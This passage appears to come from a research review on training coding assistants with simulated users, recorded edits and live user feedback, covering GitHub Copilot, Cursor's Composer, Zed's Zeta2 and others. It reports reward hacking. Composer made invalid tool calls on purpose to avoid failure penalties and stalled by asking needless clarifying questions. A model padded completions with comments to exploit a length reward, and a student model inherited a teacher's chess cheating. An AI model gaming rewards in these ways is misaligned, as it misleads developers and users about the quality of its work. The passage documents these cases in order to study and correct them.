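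Evidence on whether assistants exploit a stand-in's quirks comes from reinforcement learning rather than the imitation experiments, in which students received no reward from the teacher's reactions. In one case, practice with a role-player raised an assistant's score with that role-player by 20 points, but people noticed no improvement. *Beyond Owls* includes an experiment that is easy to confuse with this, in which students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at a chess task tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Those students inherited the teacher's willingness to cheat rather than discovering a weakness in the teacher.

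It is harder to establish whether an assistant comes to expect users to behave like its stand-in. The Minecraft assistants showed something like this, since one trained with a clone slowed down a player who built very differently from the clone. For language, the closest evidence here is a test by Blank and colleagues. They took the internal direction that a trait produces in a model and checked whether adding it helped the model predict text written under that trait. It helped most reliably when the same model had written the text. Adding OLMo's directions worsened its predictions of Qwen's numbers and didn't help it predict Qwen's ordinary prose.

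A simulated user's goal is a hidden instruction that shapes what the simulator writes, so an assistant may infer the goal more easily when the simulator uses the same base model as the assistant. This is a guess based on a test about animals and emotions. The test included no text written by people, and no assistant had to act on what it inferred.

A direct test would give the same goals to people and to a model from the assistant's family, then compare how often the assistant infers the goal from the people's messages and from the model's. A higher score on the model's messages wouldn't be enough, because models tend to state their goals more fully than people do, which helps any reader. The test would also need a second assistant from another family for comparison.

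Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Qwen assistant correctly infers 80% of goals from Qwen's messages and 65% from people's. If a Llama assistant also gets 80% and 65%, Qwen's messages are clearer than people's. If the Llama assistant gets 70% and 65%, 10 of the Qwen assistant's 15 extra points come from reading its own model family's text. Running the test before and after the Qwen assistant practices with a Qwen simulator would show how much of that 10-point advantage the practice added and whether it made the assistant worse at understanding people.

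## Code editors that train on recorded edits and live users

Companies that make code editors can avoid some of the problems with stand-ins, because they can record people programming and see which suggestions those people accept. GitHub and Cursor have described how they train on such data. Both companies report their own results, giving percentage changes without sample sizes, margins of error or underlying rates. But the people in their live tests were doing their own work rather than tasks set by researchers.

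### Finished changes are a poor record of editing

GitHub added next edit suggestions to Copilot in February 2025. The feature predicts the change a programmer will make next. For example, after the programmer renames a variable in one place, it may suggest renaming it in another. The programmer doesn't write a request, so the model has to infer what the programmer intends from the code and recent edits. It also has to recognize when the programmer would rather have no suggestion.

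GitHub wrote in 2025 that it began training its model on the company's own pull requests, which are sets of finished changes that programmers submit for review before they become part of a project. The resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code or the line someone was typing, and it often did nothing. In internal tests, it did worse than a model with no special training.

The problem with the pull requests was that they recorded human behavior poorly, not that a model had produced them. Like finished contest submissions, they leave out the order of the edits and any abandoned attempts. They also contain almost no moments when the right action is to leave the code alone. The lack of such moments can't explain why the model so often did nothing, and GitHub doesn't give a reason. Perhaps half-written code was too unlike the training data.

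The team then recorded editing sessions by volunteers inside the company. A model trained on these recordings was the first to beat the untuned models, and a small, carefully selected set of recordings worked better than a larger, less selective one. GitHub gives no figures for either comparison.

A model trained on recordings of real people can still learn the wrong behavior if developers choose the wrong moments from them. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes training a second model to predict where in a file the programmer will go next. The team replayed recorded sessions and turned every cursor movement into a training example. Colleagues who tried the model found it suggested jumps too often, because the data contained far fewer examples of staying on a line than of leaving it. The team then added examples of staying put, such as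 when someone is halfway through typing a name.

In a live test, people wrote 23% more code through the feature with the new model than with the standard version, but they rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. The team then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model more the closer its predicted jump was to where the programmer's cursor eventually went. The training raised the amount of code written through the feature and lowered the rejection rate. The reward came from what people did, so the team didn't need a model to judge the jumps.

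### A model as grader

For the main feature, GitHub had a large reasoning model grade proposed edits against written criteria, including how easy the change was to read on screen, and used the grades as rewards. This let the team train on code for which nobody had recorded the next edit. It kept revising the criteria as it found new kinds of unhelpful suggestions. For the November 2025 release, it also used models to filter out ambiguous examples and added training data distilled from larger models.

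GitHub tested each release against the version then in use, on a small share of live requests. The last column below is calculated from the first two, assuming the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that people accept.

| Release in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Accepted suggestions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | about +30% |
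| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | about 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | about −4% |

On this reading, the May and November models were better mainly because they interrupted people less. People accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. This improvement resembles what participants liked about Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant, but it is weak evidence that the models understood intent better. Each release also changed several things at once, including speed, so the tests don't show what the distilled data or the grader contributed.

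GitHub's *The road to better completions*, about Copilot's older feature for completing code at the cursor, warns against relying on the acceptance rate, because a model can raise it by offering many short, simple suggestions. GitHub also counts how many accepted characters remain in the code, and reports a 20% increase in that count for a newer model.

An early version of that model learned to write long completions padded with comments because its reward favored length. GitHub then penalized unnecessary comments. The training rewarded quality, relevance and helpfulness, and a language-model judge scored the same three qualities in tests before release. Because those tests closely matched the training reward, the live tests provide a more independent check.

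### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Cursor, another code editor, has its own model, Composer, which carries out whole requests by reading files, editing them and running commands. Most of its training takes place in simulated sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) formally describes a process in which the user supplies a prompt and the model acts until it finishes, with no further messages from the user.

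To make its test prompts realistic, Cursor takes them from its engineers' own sessions. Half are under 390 characters, compared with medians of 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks, although Cursor's tasks require far larger code changes. In one prompt, an engineer complains about an error message, links to some code and logs, and asks for a fix. Public benchmarks usually spell out the task, so they are a much weaker test of whether a model can infer what someone wants.

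Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, say that it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it. They call research on user simulators promising but say that a simulated user always introduces some error. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on the reactions of its customers:

1. Customers use the current version of Composer, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
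2. A program converts their reactions into rewards, and the team updates the model.
3. The new version goes through a set of tests, to check that it hasn't become worse in some unexpected way.
4. If the results are good, customers get the new version.

One cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor quickly sees how people respond to each new version, and nearly all the data in each cycle come from the version it is training.

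In live tests with Composer 1.5, the method increased the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the drop in complaints.

Composer still learned ways to earn reward without helping. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

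In the second episode, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward made it stop asking. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the change while monitoring the model and adjusted the reward.

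In the dinner recipe example, overly forthcoming simulated users trained an assistant to ask too few questions. Here, training on real users led to too many questions, and those questions had little to do with uncertainty about what the user wanted. Training on real users avoids the errors of simulating people, but developers still have to turn people's reactions into a number, and a model can exploit mistakes in that conversion.

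Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when real people depend on the result, and that each one works like a bug report. This is plausible for failures that users notice, but a user who doesn't check an edit may leave a bad one in place, and the model would be rewarded for it.

### Editors trained on edits that models wrote

Other companies train on data that is partly or mostly synthetic. Zed, another code editor, collects cursor positions, recent edits and surrounding code from users who opt in, according to its *How We Developed Zeta2* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 then writes a suggested next edit, and Zed trains a small model, Zeta2, to reproduce that suggestion rather than what the user wrote next.

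Zed first tried to build examples from commits, the saved sets of changes in a project's history, by having a language model reconstruct the order in which the edits might have happened. The sequences were too clean, with none of the typos, second thoughts and self-corrections of real programming. GitHub's pull requests also lacked the order of the edits, and Zed's experience suggests that having a model fill it in doesn't solve the problem.

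Using a model for the answers caused a different fault. Zeta2 would sometimes delete the few characters a user had typed, as if they were a mistake. Zed traced this to Claude, which tended to tidy the whole region instead of continuing what the user had started. Zed rewrote Claude's instructions and gave it a more detailed history of recent edits. It also sends faulty predictions to a second model for repair. Augment Code's *The AI research behind Next Edit* reports that the company simulated user interactions to build its model's training data, and that this model also tended to undo the user's recent changes.

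Independent researchers have found the same tendency in leading chat models. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, collected 53,600 edits that more than 1,000 developers had made to AI-written code. They also wrote 15 small problems in which a model is given AI-written code and a developer's first change, and has to predict the finished version. In 71% of their errors, the leading models undid the developer's change.

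| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Best small model trained on real edits |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, from 0 to 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

Leading models also changed an average of 3.5 lines that they should have left alone, while the small models trained on real edits changed 1.5. Training on recorded edits seems to have taught the small models to make fewer unnecessary changes, but not enough about what the developer was trying to do. Sometimes they changed too little, adding nothing to the developer's first edit. The comparison can't show what the same training would do for a large model.

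Zed's *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up* (2026) reports that Zeta2's acceptance rate is 30% higher than that of its predecessor, Zeta1. Some of that gain may come from other differences, since Zeta2 learned from nearly 100,000 examples, compared with about 500 for Zeta1, and sees more of the surrounding code. The result shows that edits written by a model can train a useful product, but not whether the users' own edits would have trained a better one.

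*How We Built Zeta2* (Kunkle, 2026) reports that Zed has started saving users' code after a prediction, once they have left it alone for ten seconds. The saved code is a noisy guide to what the user wanted when the prediction was made, because the user may have changed their mind or an AI agent may have rewritten everything. Zed's proposed filter generates many predictions from a model and checks whether any come close to the saved code. If one does, Zed generally trains on that prediction instead of the saved code.

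This filter removes noise, but also anything people do that the model never predicts. That would include any habits common among people but rare in models, the habits a developer would most want from human data. Kunkle prefers examples that the model almost gets right, so the method can still teach it something, such as functions introduced after its original training.

Some open models learn from public repositories instead. Sweep's *Open sourcing a 1.5B parameter Next-Edit Autocomplete Model* describes training on about 100,000 examples, mostly from popular GitHub projects. The model suggested changes that were too large, which Sweep attributes to finished files being wordier than code in progress. Sweep then used reinforcement learning with simple rules that limited the size of changes and checked that the code could be parsed. According to Sweep's *Building next-edit autocomplete for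 JetBrains*, a larger language model wrote the example edits for an earlier model.

Sweep's model got 67.8% of benchmark edits exactly right, compared with 43.3% for Zed's Zeta, but Sweep built the benchmark and reports no test with users. Sweep requires an exact match because it thinks a next edit usually has only one correct answer. Zed thinks there is no single correct answer, and compares Zeta2's edits with three different edits by Claude. Sweep's view fits routine changes, such as repeating the last edit elsewhere. When the user could reasonably make several different edits, an exact match with one of them is weak evidence that the model inferred the user's goal.

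Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Next Edit Prediction*, also trained on commits and used GPT-4o mini to select those in which the last edit followed logically from the earlier ones. Their best model predicted 51.4% of edits exactly, compared with 46.7% for the best commercial models. But they tested it on 210 commits chosen by similar rules, all of which only added code. A model that had never seen anyone delete or abandon an edit would score just as well on this test, so the test couldn't detect the weakness that GitHub found when people tried its model.

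A talk from AI Engineer (2025) describes the reverse of Zed's approach. The trading firm Jane Street recorded its programmers' edits but had no record of what they would have asked an assistant to do. It had a language model describe each edit in detail, then shorten the description until it resembled something a person would type. Because the requests are synthetic, a model trained on these pairs learns one language model's approximation of how people leave things out.

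### Human records that contain model output

Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained on data from individual Copilot users unless they opt out. It says that training on earlier data from Microsoft employees raised acceptance rates in several programming languages, but gives no figures. The new data include suggestions that users accept or modify, so a record of what a person did in the editor also contains text that a model wrote.

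Developers often leave model-written code as it is. In 36% of the cases that Liang, Bairathi and colleagues followed, developers had added less than 5% of the final code themselves. The researchers also cite an earlier collection of 18,000 coding-agent sessions in which the agents wrote 55% of the code.

Public code also contains a mix of human and AI writing. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Simone Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 29% of the new Python functions that US developers contributed. They used a classifier to examine more than 30 million contributions from about 160,000 people. According to the 2025 preprint, the classifier had learned from functions written in 2018, before capable models existed, and from similar functions written by AI. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* dates the estimate to the end of 2024,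 before coding agents were common.

More recent counts rely on traces that agents leave, such as configuration files and signatures. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, found traces in at least 72% of projects created after August 2025, compared with 26% of older ones. Many of the new projects are AI tools, so they may not be typical. A trace also shows only that someone used an agent, not how much of the code the agent wrote.

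Developers who want purely human code can't reliably filter out code written by AI. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, identified 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A search for the agent's account name would have found only 3.3% of them. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, removed agents' signatures from commits and trained detectors on what was left. With agents making 5.9% of commits, as in their data, only a third of the commits that the best detector flagged had carried an agent's signature. Some of the others may also have come from agents, because the researchers labeled a commit human if they found no signature.

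Suppose people write a certain kind of comment in 10% of their functions, models write it in 60% of theirs, and models wrote 29% of the functions in a collection. The comment then appears in 24.5% of the collection, so an assistant trained on it will predict the comment more than twice as often as people write it. Testing the assistant on other functions from the same collection won't reveal the error, because they have the same mixture of human and model code.

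Code from before 2021 would avoid this problem, but it survives mostly as finished work, which shows little about how people edited it. Most recordings of editing are recent, so many come from people who were using an AI assistant. A code editor can at least mark the text that its own model inserted, but it may not recognize code pasted from elsewhere.

Records that mix human edits with model suggestions aren't necessarily bad for training a code editor. Its users now work with models, and how they accept, change and delete suggestions is real human behavior that the editor has to predict. But it would be a mistake to treat accepted text as something the person would have written, since accepting a suggestion shows only that it was good enough to keep.

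In surveys and rating tasks, by contrast, researchers usually want the person's own answer. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each, and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk for using a language model. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) matched 408 Prolific workers' ChatGPT histories with their submissions. It found that AI help was rare and came mostly from a few workers, but that researchers routinely approved the AI-assisted submissions.

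The choice of recruitment website therefore matters for evidence about assistants. Suh and colleagues used Prolific to recruit the people who compared their chat assistants, while Wu and colleagues used Mechanical Turk for CollabLLM. The survey can't show whether any of Wu and colleagues' participants used a model, because it took place later and involved a different task. If any had pasted in a chatbot's messages, the assistant would have been talking to another stand-in, and Wu and colleagues would have counted the result as evidence from people.
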